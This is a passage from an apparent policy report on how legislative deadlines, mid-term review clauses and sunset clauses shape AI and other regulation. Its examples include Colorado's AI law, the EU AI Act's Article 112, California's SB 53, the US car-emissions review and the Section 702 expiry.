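The United States has a firmer deadline, because bills that have not become law lapse when each two-year Congress ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers.

Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were then still negotiating the draft of one of the most ambitious plans, a bill for the most advanced models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of a model judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, and the law would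 override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By mid-September they had published no text, and Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. They had less than four months left to pass the bill, with a national election during that time.

The same date also affects the Great American AI Act, which is still a draft, and the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill in the new Congress, but it has to go through committee again, possibly with members who took no part in the earlier talks. A draft that nobody has introduced cannot formally lapse, but its supporters can lose their seats or committee posts, which can undo the agreements they had reached.

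### Why AI bills end up in the defence bill

Members of Congress who doubt that their bill will pass alone often try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence policy law that has passed every year since 1961. In the Senate, a minority can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, and the defence bill reliably gets those votes. An AI provision inside it therefore needs no floor time or majority of its own.

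The timing also suits anyone trying to pass a measure before a Congress ends. The defence bills of 2020, 2022 and 2024 all became law between 23 December and 1 January. The 2020 bill included the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a federal programme to coordinate AI research. President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended.

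But party and committee leaders settle the final text of the defence bill among themselves, often within a few weeks, and they remove whatever might lose the bill votes. In late 2025, House leaders tried to use the bill to override state AI laws, but they had to leave the provision out. A few months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a time-limited ban on such laws. The defence bill is a good place for a research programme or testing centre that few people oppose. A power to block the release of a commercial model would be much harder to keep in the bill.

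The defence bill comes back every year, so legislators can review its provisions every 12 months without a separate promise to revisit them. However, the armed services committees control the bill, and they have more reason to keep military rules current than rules for chatbots or hospitals.

### Colorado's short sessions

Colorado's legislature meets for 120 days a year, from January to May. On 10 April 2024, its members introduced a bill on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. The law gave developers and users of these systems until 1 February 2026 to start taking reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Polis had reservations and asked legislators to improve the law before then.

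Legislators had one full regular session left before that date, and it ended in May 2025 without agreement. In August, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a gap in the state budget. Legislators again failed to agree on a rewrite of the AI law and moved its start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that mostly requires telling people when AI has affected a decision about them. The new law starts on 1 January 2027.

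The short calendar affected each step. Legislators passed the first version in four weeks at the end of a session, which left little time to find out whether companies could comply. When they met for a few days to deal with a budget crisis, the only change enough of them could accept was a new date. As in Brussels, they had to act by a deadline that left too little time to solve the problem.

### How long each stage took

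| | Introduced | Passed or ended | Main duties apply | Introduction to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU amendment, ban on intimate images | November 2025, without the ban | In force July 2026 | December 2026 | Just over 12 months |
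| Canada's AI bill | June 2022 | Died January 2025 | Never | None, after almost 31 months |
| Colorado's AI law | April 2024 | Signed May 2024, replaced May 2026 | January 2027 | Almost 33 months |

Colorado passed its law about 30 times as fast as the EU, but companies there will have waited more than two and a half years after the governor signed it for their first duties to take effect. The EU's high-risk rules took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and will take another 40 to apply to the first companies. In both cases, a faster legislature would have removed at most half of the delay. The rest came from implementation, which politicians tend to notice least.

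The ban on intimate images was quick partly because it needed little preparation. Providers could compare their filters with those of competitors, and they did not have to wait for a standards body to finish a document. The high-risk duties, however, depended on standards and authorities that did not exist when legislators set the date. In such cases, drafters can name a fallback in the law, such as a developer's own published test methods, to apply until the official standard is ready. A late standard would then make the duty less uniform for a while but would not delay its start.

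## Mid-term reviews: making a scheduled check change something

Colorado and the EU both changed their AI laws in a hurry because a start date was close. Legislators can plan for such changes by writing a mid-term review into the law, which requires somebody to check on a set date whether the law's assumptions still hold. But the review may only produce a report that nobody acts on.

A drafter first has to decide who will do the review. The agency that wrote the rule knows it best but may also want to defend it. The drafter also has to decide whether reviewers will use whatever evidence reaches them or the law will pay people to collect it. The review should come late enough for experience to build up and early enough for companies to adjust. Most importantly, the drafter has to decide what must happen in response to the findings.

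### From a report to an automatic change

Reviews can be graded by how much has to happen at the end of them:

| What must follow | Example | If nobody acts on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| A report only | California's yearly advice on the definitions in its AI law, SB 53 | The rule stays |
| A report, with a duty to propose changes if they are needed | The EU's general evaluation of the AI Act, due in 2029 | The rule stays |
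| A decision to keep or reopen the rule | The US check on car-emissions standards, due by April 2018 | The rule stays, but the agency has missed a legal deadline |
| A change that happens unless somebody stops it | Closures of US military bases | The change takes effect |

The last row is the only one in which the default outcome is a change. Members of Congress rarely vote to close a base in their own district, so a 1990 law let closures go ahead without a vote to approve them. An independent commission drew up a list, the president accepted or rejected it as a whole, and an accepted list went ahead unless Congress voted it down within 45 days. Congress never voted one down in four rounds between 1991 and 2005. An AI law could use the same method for a list of required safety tests, with the revised list taking effect on 1 July each year unless the legislature objects. But a reviewer's mistakes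 would take effect just as easily, so the method suits lists and numbers better than penalties.

A duty to propose changes is often weaker than it looks, because it usually applies only "where appropriate" and the reviewer decides what is appropriate. Drafters can easily strengthen it by requiring the reviewer to explain publicly why whenever it proposes no changes.

Reports are still useful, since they cost little and give critics something to quote, but they do not shorten the review interval by themselves. If an agency reports every year but the legislature reopens the law every five years, the interval is still five years, and the evidence behind the rule gets just as old as it would without the reports.

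### Five programmes out of 32

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched US regulation, mainly of health, safety and the environment, for programmes that update old rules as knowledge improves. To count as "planned adaptation", a programme needed a prior commitment to re-examine a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that purpose.

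The researchers collected 32 initiatives from an earlier survey of federal agencies and by asking lawyers and officials. They excluded more than half, either because they could not confirm that anyone had carried the initiatives out or because the initiatives involved only minor changes, such as to reporting procedures. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these had been kept.

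Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence without changing rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for example, had published a series of studies on the effects of past car-safety rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no case where anyone had used one to adjust a rule.

The five remaining programmes covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines already on sale, human nutrition and animal feed. Five out of 32 is not a success rate for review clauses, because the researchers had no complete list of such clauses to sample from and called their survey preliminary. The six unconfirmed promises are better evidence, and they suggest that a review cycle announced in a policy statement is worth very little.

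Air pollution has the best-developed review process of the five. Since 1980, Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the science, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider changing the standard. EPA has often run late, and it began several reviews only after opponents won a court order. Still, it has completed reviews for all six pollutants, making some standards stricter and others looser.

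The reviews also changed what EPA measured. The early particle standard covered everything floating in the air, because the concern was visible black smoke. When studies found that smaller particles did more harm, EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. An AI safety rule may need a similar change, for instance from counting training compute to testing what a model can do, and a review that is only allowed to adjust a number could not make it.

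The new evidence on particles came from research that Congress had deliberately funded. It gave EPA more research money than the agency had asked for, and a ten-year programme aimed at the questions that the next reviews would have to answer. McCray and colleagues argue that prompting such research is a main benefit of scheduled reviews, because nobody has much reason to study a question that the government treats as closed. A drafter could apply this to AI by paying a testing institute to produce particular measurements before each review date.

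In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. The separation is sharpest in aircraft safety. In 1975, Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, out of the transport department after critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's advice on faulty cargo doors. By the time of the survey, the board had made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities had carried out more than 80% of them.

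McCray and colleagues also found that Congress or other outsiders had imposed these reviews on the agencies. Some officials said that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, and the researchers accept that companies may resent obeying a rule that could soon disappear. A drafter should therefore put the review in the statute, fund it, and allow outsiders to sue if the agency misses the date. Without such lawsuits, the five-year air pollution reviews would probably have run much later.

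### Late reviews in the EU

The EU writes review clauses into much of its legislation. In 2016 its three main institutions made a non-binding agreement to systematically consider including one in each new law. A checklist from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) collects the review clauses adopted between January 2022 and September 2024, so that parliamentary committees can see whether the Commission is meeting them.

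It is hard to give a single figure for how often the Commission publishes such reviews on time, partly because it gives them several names, including evaluation, fitness check and report. Punctuality varies widely between laws. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, required a report by 25 May 2020 and another four years later. The Commission published the first one month late and the second two months late.

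The Database Directive of 1996 did much worse. It gave companies a new right over collections of data they had paid to assemble, and it required a report by the end of 2000 and every three years after that, with proposals for changes where necessary. The Commission published its first evaluation in December 2005, almost five years late. It found no proof that the right had led to more databases, and it listed abolishing the right as one option. No proposal followed, and the second evaluation came only in 2018. Legislators narrowed the right in 2023, in another law on data.

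The privacy law's far greater prominence may explain the difference. Two laws are also too few to show what is typical. But in the database case, lateness was the smaller problem, because the Commission could have left the right unchanged even if the 2005 evaluation had arrived on time.

The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission does not always use its reviews of existing laws when it assesses the likely effects of new ones, according to the Court's summary as reproduced in LUMSA's *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation*. A drafter can require the reviewer to address each earlier finding in any later proposal, which at least makes the evidence harder to lose.

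### The American car review

The review of US car-emissions standards is the clearest case of politics overriding a review. This happened even though the review had almost every feature a drafter could want, including a deadline, a list of questions, a technical report, public comment and a final decision.

In October 2012, EPA and NHTSA set standards for model year 2017 to 2025 cars. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Mid-Term Evaluation of Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* records that carmakers and labour unions were among the supporters. Engines and fuel prices are hard to predict thirteen years ahead, and the law let NHTSA set its fuel-economy standards for only five model years at a time. EPA therefore promised to check whether its own standards for 2022 to 2025 were still "appropriate".

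The regulation required a draft technical report by 15 November 2017 and a decision by 1 April 2018. EPA had to consider eight factors, including the available technology, costs, safety and the effect on the car industry. If it found the standards inappropriate, it had to begin writing new ones, which could be stricter or looser. The old standards would stay in force until it finished.

EPA and NHTSA published the 1,217-page technical report in July 2016 with California's air regulator, which had agreed to accept cars that met the federal standards. EPA then proposed to keep the standards. It confirmed them on 12 January 2017, more than 14 months before the deadline and eight days before Donald Trump became president.

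There was good evidence for keeping the standards. EPA's *Final Determination* (2017) estimated the cost of the last four years' improvements at $875 per car, down from about $1,100 in the 2012 forecast. Carmakers had also adopted some efficient petrol engines that the 2012 rule had not anticipated. EPA expected carmakers to be able to comply even if only about 3% of new cars were fully electric.

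Part of the rule had already adjusted without any change to its text. Each company's target depends on the size of the vehicles it sells, and Americans were buying more trucks than EPA had expected, so the projected average for 2025 rose from 163 grams of carbon dioxide per mile to 173. A formula like this keeps a rule workable between reviews, but in this case it did so by allowing more pollution.

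In March 2017, Trump announced that he would cancel the decision. EPA took comments for 45 days, held a hearing, and reversed itself in April 2018. EPA's *Mid-Term Evaluation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards for Model Year 2022-2025* (2018) concluded that the standards "may be too stringent". The document ran to 11 pages in the Federal Register and drew heavily on carmakers' comments.

Some of EPA's evidence was new. In model year 2016, many companies for the first time needed credits saved from earlier years to comply. The agency's complaint about fuel prices was weaker, because the 2017 decision had already replaced the 2012 forecast and tested the results with petrol at about $2 a gallon. EPA also doubted that enough people would buy electric cars. That was too pessimistic, since electric cars made up about 8% of US sales in 2024, helped by subsidies.

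California, other states, environmental groups and electricity companies sued. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case in *State of California v. EPA* (2019) because EPA had not yet changed any standard. A court could have reviewed a decision to keep the standards, but could not review a decision to reopen them until EPA had written replacements. EPA could therefore withdraw its earlier conclusion without first defending the new one in court.

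The judges did protect the technical record, holding that the 2016 report and its supporting evidence still stood and that EPA would have to give a reasoned explanation for any new standard that departed from them. At the hearing in the D.C. Circuit (2019), a lawyer for the challengers argued that a single shared body of evidence had been a condition of the original deal with California. That was an advocate's account, but it shows why a joint record matters. It makes the evidence hard for any side to ignore, even when they disagree about what follows from it.

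In August 2018 the agencies had proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level. NHTSA (2020) announced the final version, which tightened the standards by 1.5% a year from 2021 to 2026, compared with roughly 5% under the 2012 rule. The old record may have helped prevent a complete freeze, although carmakers and states were also pressing for a compromise.

The next administration reversed direction again. EPA (2021) wrote in its proposal that the 2020 rule had "significantly weakened" the standards, and on 30 December 2021 the agency published stricter ones for 2023 to 2026 (EPA, 2021). In February 2026, it repealed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, having withdrawn the scientific and legal finding on which they depended (EPA, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In just over nine years, the government had confirmed the 2012 standards, rejected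 them, weakened them, tightened them and repealed them.

### What a drafter can take from the car review

The early decision probably did little for its supporters. A law firm predicted on JD Supra that it would make a change of course "much more difficult", and the new administration did take until 2020 to replace the standards. But if the outgoing officials had left the review unfinished, their successors could have reached the opposite conclusion by the original deadline of April 2018 and would still have needed a full rulemaking to replace the standards.

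The haste also let opponents argue that the review had been rushed. EPA had allowed less than 30 days for comments, over the Christmas holidays, and announced its decision within two weeks of the comment deadline. The regulation set a deadline for the decision but no earliest date. A drafter could specify a window of a few months, well away from a change of government, and a minimum comment period. This would not stop a determined successor, but it would remove that argument.

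Keeping the 2012 standards in force until EPA finished a new rule gave more protection than the timing of the review did. Companies therefore had to keep following the standards for more than three years after Trump took office. If the regulation had suspended the standards as soon as EPA found them inappropriate, an 11-page notice would have been enough to end them.

The regulation should also have set conditions for reopening a finished review. It could have required an updated technical report from the same three agencies and allowed a court to examine the decision to reopen. Even then, a later EPA could have amended its own regulation, so a review required by statute would have been harder to avoid.

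None of these changes would have settled the dispute over whether the federal government should limit cars' greenhouse gases at all. An administration could still oppose the standards even if the technical report showed that they were cheaper to meet than expected. AI safety rules face the same risk. A government that thinks a testing duty mainly helps foreign competitors can use a review meant to update the tests as a chance to remove them.

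Allowing reviews to strengthen an AI rule but never weaken it would be risky, because a compute threshold that nobody can raise would cover hundreds of ordinary models within a few years. It would be safer to write down the rule's purpose and let reviewers change anything that no longer serves it.

### China's evaluations and its new planning law

China evaluates each five-year plan around its midpoint. Since 2007, a law on legislative oversight has required governments to submit the evaluation to the standing committee of their people's congress, the smaller body that acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions. If the evaluation shows that the plan needs changing, the government must ask the committee to approve the change.

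The State Council submitted its evaluation of the 14th plan in December 2023, 13 months after ChatGPT's release. This was the obvious time to reconsider the plan's assumptions about AI. The evaluation reported that most of the 20 headline targets were on schedule, but that cuts in energy use and carbon emissions per unit of economic output were behind.

Three of the 20 targets dealt with innovation: growth in research spending, the number of valuable patents per 10,000 people, and the digital industries' share of the economy. By the end of 2023, China had 11.8 such patents per 10,000 people and needed 12 by 2025. Officials could truthfully report good progress on technology from figures like these, but the figures don't measure what AI models can do. The evaluation checked whether the country was carrying out the plan, and it was poorly suited to finding out whether the plan still made sense.

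After the review, in May 2024, the State Council published an action plan to speed up energy saving, with numerical targets for that year and the next. The five-year plan's few lines on AI did not change, and the government dealt with chatbots through separate rules. A shortfall against a numerical target is easy for a review to detect and embarrassing for officials to ignore. To catch a shift in the middle of a cycle, every review also needs to include the question of which original assumptions have failed, preferably answered by someone who did not write them.

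The National Development Planning Law, which took effect on 12 March 2026, gives the system a firmer legal basis. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reports that it formalises the monitoring of plans, with evaluations at the midpoint and the end. A briefing on the website PolicyCN, *National Development Planning Law*, adds that the legislature's standing committee must review the mid-term reports, which must be made public. Superiors will also consider the results when they assess governments' performance.

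The law also makes plans harder to change. According to an automatically generated digest beside Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026), revisions must follow statutory procedures. Zhou Guangquan, a senior official of the legislature, said one aim was to prevent economic cycles or changes of personnel from easily altering long-term priorities. This argument from commitment has some merit for a railway programme, but making plans harder to change may delay corrections when a plan is wrong about a technology.

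Critics think the new law reduces accountability. The consultancy Trivium China headlined its analysis *New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026). That could be true even with the duty to publish evaluations, because the public may be able to read a report and still have no say in which questions it covers, who writes it or what the government does next. The first real test will be the evaluation of the 15th plan, probably in 2028. A useful evaluation would explain whether the promised AI monitoring exists and what it has found.

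### Article 112 of the AI Act

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision is working. It must also evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, and propose amendments where appropriate.

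The yearly review requirement made the ban on intimate images easier to justify but did not cause it. The Commission's first proposal to amend the Act, 15 months after it entered into force, left the list of bans unchanged. Legislators added the ban themselves, under pressure from the Grok affair. In the recitals, the European Union cites the duty to keep the list under review as part of the background.

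The yearly check under Article 112 also leaves out the chapter on general-purpose models, where the technology is moving fastest. The general review in 2029 is the first scheduled review that must cover it. By then GPT-4, on which the negotiators based the compute threshold, will be almost six and a half years old. The Commission may act sooner, and it has a separate power to adjust the threshold.

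The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties but left the review dates in Article 112 unchanged. When the August 2028 report is due, the duties will have applied to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, for only eight months. For AI built into regulated products, they will begin that same day. The Commission will therefore have to judge the high-risk rules with hardly any experience of them. Drafters can avoid this by counting the review date from the day the duties start to apply, with a fixed latest date in case the duties are postponed again.

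The Act also requires the Commission to monitor the codes of practice and publish its assessment of whether they are adequate. Developers can follow such a code to show that they meet the duties on models, and the code contains much of the practical detail on testing. But the Commission only has to monitor the codes "regularly", a word the July amendment kept, so it can choose the interval. Requiring a yearly review would have been a small addition, and the rules that go out of date soonest would then have been reviewed most often.

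### California's yearly advice

SB 53 comes closer to that. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions so they still describe the most advanced models and the companies with the resources to build them.

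The department must consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. It must also favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training. These criteria protect legal certainty, but they make the department more likely to choose compute thresholds, since a developer cannot know before training what a model will be able to do. The department might therefore recommend a different compute threshold when it would be better to measure something other than compute.

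Its evidence should improve from 2027, when the state's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a yearly summary of the serious incidents that developers report to it. If several incidents came from models below the threshold, that would be a strong reason to change the definition.

The department sends its recommendations to the legislature and cannot change the definitions itself. The recommendations do at least arrive in time for that year's bills, which members can usually introduce until the second half of February. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the advice, unless a two-thirds majority voted to make it apply at once. If the legislature did nothing, the 2026 definitions would stay in force while the department wrote its next report.

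This arrangement leaves an important decision to elected members, who would have to answer for exempting a large company or burdening a small one. The law could preserve their control and still make them respond to the advice, for example by requiring a vote on the department's recommendations by the end of each session. Members who wanted to keep an old definition would then have to vote against changing it.

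## Sunset clauses: what should expire, and what should not

If the California legislature ignores the yearly advice on SB 53, the old definitions stay in force. A sunset clause reverses that default by ending all or part of a law on a set date unless legislators act. Members who want to keep the rule then have to win another vote, so opponents can end it just by blocking renewal.

Expiry can be automatic or depend on a vote in the legislature (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). Legislatures mostly use sunset clauses for extraordinary or controversial measures, such as the restrictions many countries adopted during the Covid-19 pandemic.

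### Why legislators might want a law to expire

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), an early systematic account of temporary laws, traces them back to the founding of the United States. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit, arguing that it would force members to reconsider the army regularly and in public.

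Gersen's main argument is that temporary laws give legislators better information. Legislators know more when they decide a second time, which helps most when their first decision has a good chance of being wrong, as is typical with new risks. After a frightening event, the public may demand more than the danger justifies, and a temporary law lets legislators act at once without committing themselves for decades. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they must face the same legislators again in three years.

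Agreement is easier too, because each side has less to lose. Suppose a testing duty would cost a developer v each year, and the developer values a cost one year later at a fraction δ of the same cost now. In today's money:

cost of a permanent duty = v / (1 − δ)

cost of an n-year duty = v(1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ)

If a duty costs the developer $10 million a year (v) and the annual discount factor (δ) is 0.9, the present value of that cost is $100 million for a permanent duty and about $41 million for a five-year one. The developer therefore has less reason to oppose the five-year version.

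Sofia Ranchordás, a law professor, recommends going further and treating some rules as experiments. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (Ranchordás, 2015), she proposes that regulators try a rule for a limited time and on a small scale, then evaluate it before deciding whether to extend it. Her examples are temporary rules that cities and states made for companies such as Uber. She also recommends "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until certain conditions hold. The Commission proposed such a clause for the EU's high-risk duties, so that they would start only after standards were ready.

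Ranchordás argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, and that this gives people more certainty in the long run. This responds to the usual objection to sunset clauses, that companies need to know what the law will be. The argument is fairly convincing for AI, since an outdated definition also gives companies little certainty.

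### What renewal costs

The developer that accepted a five-year duty will face the same choice in year five, with another $41 million at stake. Stopping a renewal is usually easier than repealing a permanent law, because supporters have to rebuild their majority for each renewal. Gersen also points out that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals with interest groups than from one long deal. For example, a member who wants donations has little reason to make a popular tax break permanent.

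Companies also behave differently under a rule that may soon end. A developer with a two-year testing duty might hire contractors instead of building its own laboratory, which would make the duty look expensive and not very useful. Legislators could then drop a rule that would have worked well if companies had expected it to last. Temporary benefits, by contrast, can look more effective than they are because companies rush to use them before they end. Gersen therefore expects expiry dates to be most informative when the new knowledge comes from outside the law, for example from scientific research. Measurements of what AI models can do fit that description, but evidence on how much a temporary testing duty costs developers does not.

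Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that many regulatory experiments are so poorly designed that their results are hard to trust. Experiments on frontier AI would be especially difficult, because a regulator that tried a new duty on the three or four leading developers would have no similar developers left to compare them with.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, rejects the main premise, that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen's examples give some support to both sides. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, and in 1986 it rewrote much of a law on toxic waste sites when the law came up for renewal. Nobody had then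 studied a full sample of temporary laws, so these cases can't show how often new evidence matters.

### What happened in the American states

The largest trial of sunset clauses began in Colorado in 1976. Campaigners, led by Common Cause, wanted to get rid of agencies that no longer served a purpose. Under Colorado's law, an agency would close on a set date unless legislators reviewed and renewed it. About half the states passed something similar, by Gersen's count, but enthusiasm faded quickly. The reviews took up a lot of time for the agencies and the committees examining them, and the benefits were uncertain.

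Studies of sunset laws in the early 1980s reached different conclusions because they looked at different effects. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1982 that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. Two years later, William Lyons and Patricia Freeman found that Tennessee's legislators examined agencies more closely as they made more use of the state's sunset law. So the deadlines made legislators pay attention, even if very little expired.

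*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) surveyed nine countries and the EU for a German foundation interested in cutting red tape, and found only limited effects. In theory, an expiry date shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the rule. The paper's explanation for the weak results is that the ministry, experts and interest groups that supported the rule are already organised and mobilise as the date approaches, while the people who would benefit from ending it are usually scattered.

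This finding is less discouraging for someone drafting a safety rule than it was for the foundation. A rule may survive several renewals because it is a good rule, not because it escaped scrutiny. But the balance of power that Wegrich and colleagues describe could be reversed for AI. The natural defenders of a testing duty are a small agency and some researchers, while the companies that would save money if it lapsed are among the richest in the world. An expiry date could therefore end a new AI duty even if it would pose little threat to a long-established agency.

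Legislators can also use a sunset deadline as leverage to pass an unrelated law. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without passing a bill to keep five licensing agencies open, including the board that licenses doctors. Nobody had seriously argued that Texas should stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, had used the bill to press for a law on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session, and legislators extended the agencies' lives that August, but the toilet law never passed.

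### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US phone and internet companies. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than issuing a separate order for each target. Congress granted the power in 2008 with an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

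The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with these targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures for such searches into law in the 2024 renewal, but the FBI had already introduced many of them itself, so the law doesn't explain the whole fall. Still, the approaching expiry date gave the FBI a good reason to improve its record, which is how Hamilton hoped temporary laws would work.

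*Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that at the next renewal, in April 2026, a group from both parties insisted that the FBI get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans, and Congress could agree on only ten more days. A further extension ran until 12 June. Before then, Democrats came to oppose any extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). A vote in the House of Representatives failed, and Section 702 expired for the first time.

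Surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders and instructions to companies in force until they expire, and protects companies that comply from lawsuits. The court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March 2026, so one advocacy group calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It had almost 350,000 targets in 2025, so it would have to drop most of them.

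As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not restored Section 702. Members were still deciding whether to add it to the annual defence bill, and more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it without a proper debate. The lapse has had no publicly measured effect on intelligence, which is unsurprising while collection continues. The government says over 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). This figure gives some idea of what is at stake next March, although it comes from the power's main user.

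Privacy campaigners think the lapse restores a protection rather than leaving a gap, because they regard Section 702 as an exception to the normal rule that the state needs a warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, greeted the expiry with an article called *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026).

### The cybersecurity law that keeps running out

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats with each other or the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026. It has since lapsed once more, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension,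 part of a stopgap spending law passed in September, runs until 11 December 2026.

Hardly anyone in the dispute over the cyber information-sharing law opposes its basic purpose. The White House wants a long renewal, and business groups are asking for a ten-year renewal to be added to the defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible and will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The expiry date gave Paul bargaining power that he wouldn't have had if the law were permanent.

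*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that industry groups and federal officials have warned that a lapse in the law could discourage companies from reporting breaches and slow the sharing of intelligence. These predictions are hard to check because nobody can easily count the reports that companies decided not to send. Short extensions probably do some damage even without a lapse, because a company's lawyers have to decide whether the company should build a sharing system around legal protection that may end in a few weeks.

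The 2015 law has a weaker transition clause than Section 702. It still protects companies for information they shared before the expiry date, but not for anything they share afterwards. The surveillance agencies could therefore keep operating as before when Section 702 expired, but a company that discovered a new attack in October 2025 could not count on the 2015 law's protection if it warned others.

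Neither deadlock arose from a new technical finding. The warrant question was at least about how Section 702 works, but the intelligence appointment was a separate dispute. Kysar's doubts look justified here, because expiry dates reliably made Congress return to both laws but gave it no particular reason to look at new evidence.

### Ten years or three for state AI laws

The most prominent American proposals to put an end date into AI policy are for temporary bans on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American developers and help their Chinese competitors. Critics, including 40 state attorneys general, replied that Congress had no national rules ready, so the ban would remove state protections without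 replacing them.

Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband funding, and then by negotiating a shorter, five-year version with exceptions for child safety. That compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Fewer senators opposed the ban than that vote suggests, because several of its supporters, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

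The draft Great American AI Act, which a Republican and a Democrat in the House published on 4 June 2026, is narrower. Its three-year preemption would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

| | Ban of 2025 | Draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 3 years |
| State laws affected | Most laws specifically about AI | Laws on developing AI models |
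| Federal duties in return | None | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| Outside checks | None | Audits of four leading developers twice a year |
| Result | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Still a draft in late 2026 |

Supporters can therefore say that developers would get one set of rules and the public would get federal protection at the same time. Opponents still think it is a bad trade. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), trade unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors is a Democrat. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The states also have more to lose than in 2025. AEI's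 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. The draft would probably suspend much of what these laws require.

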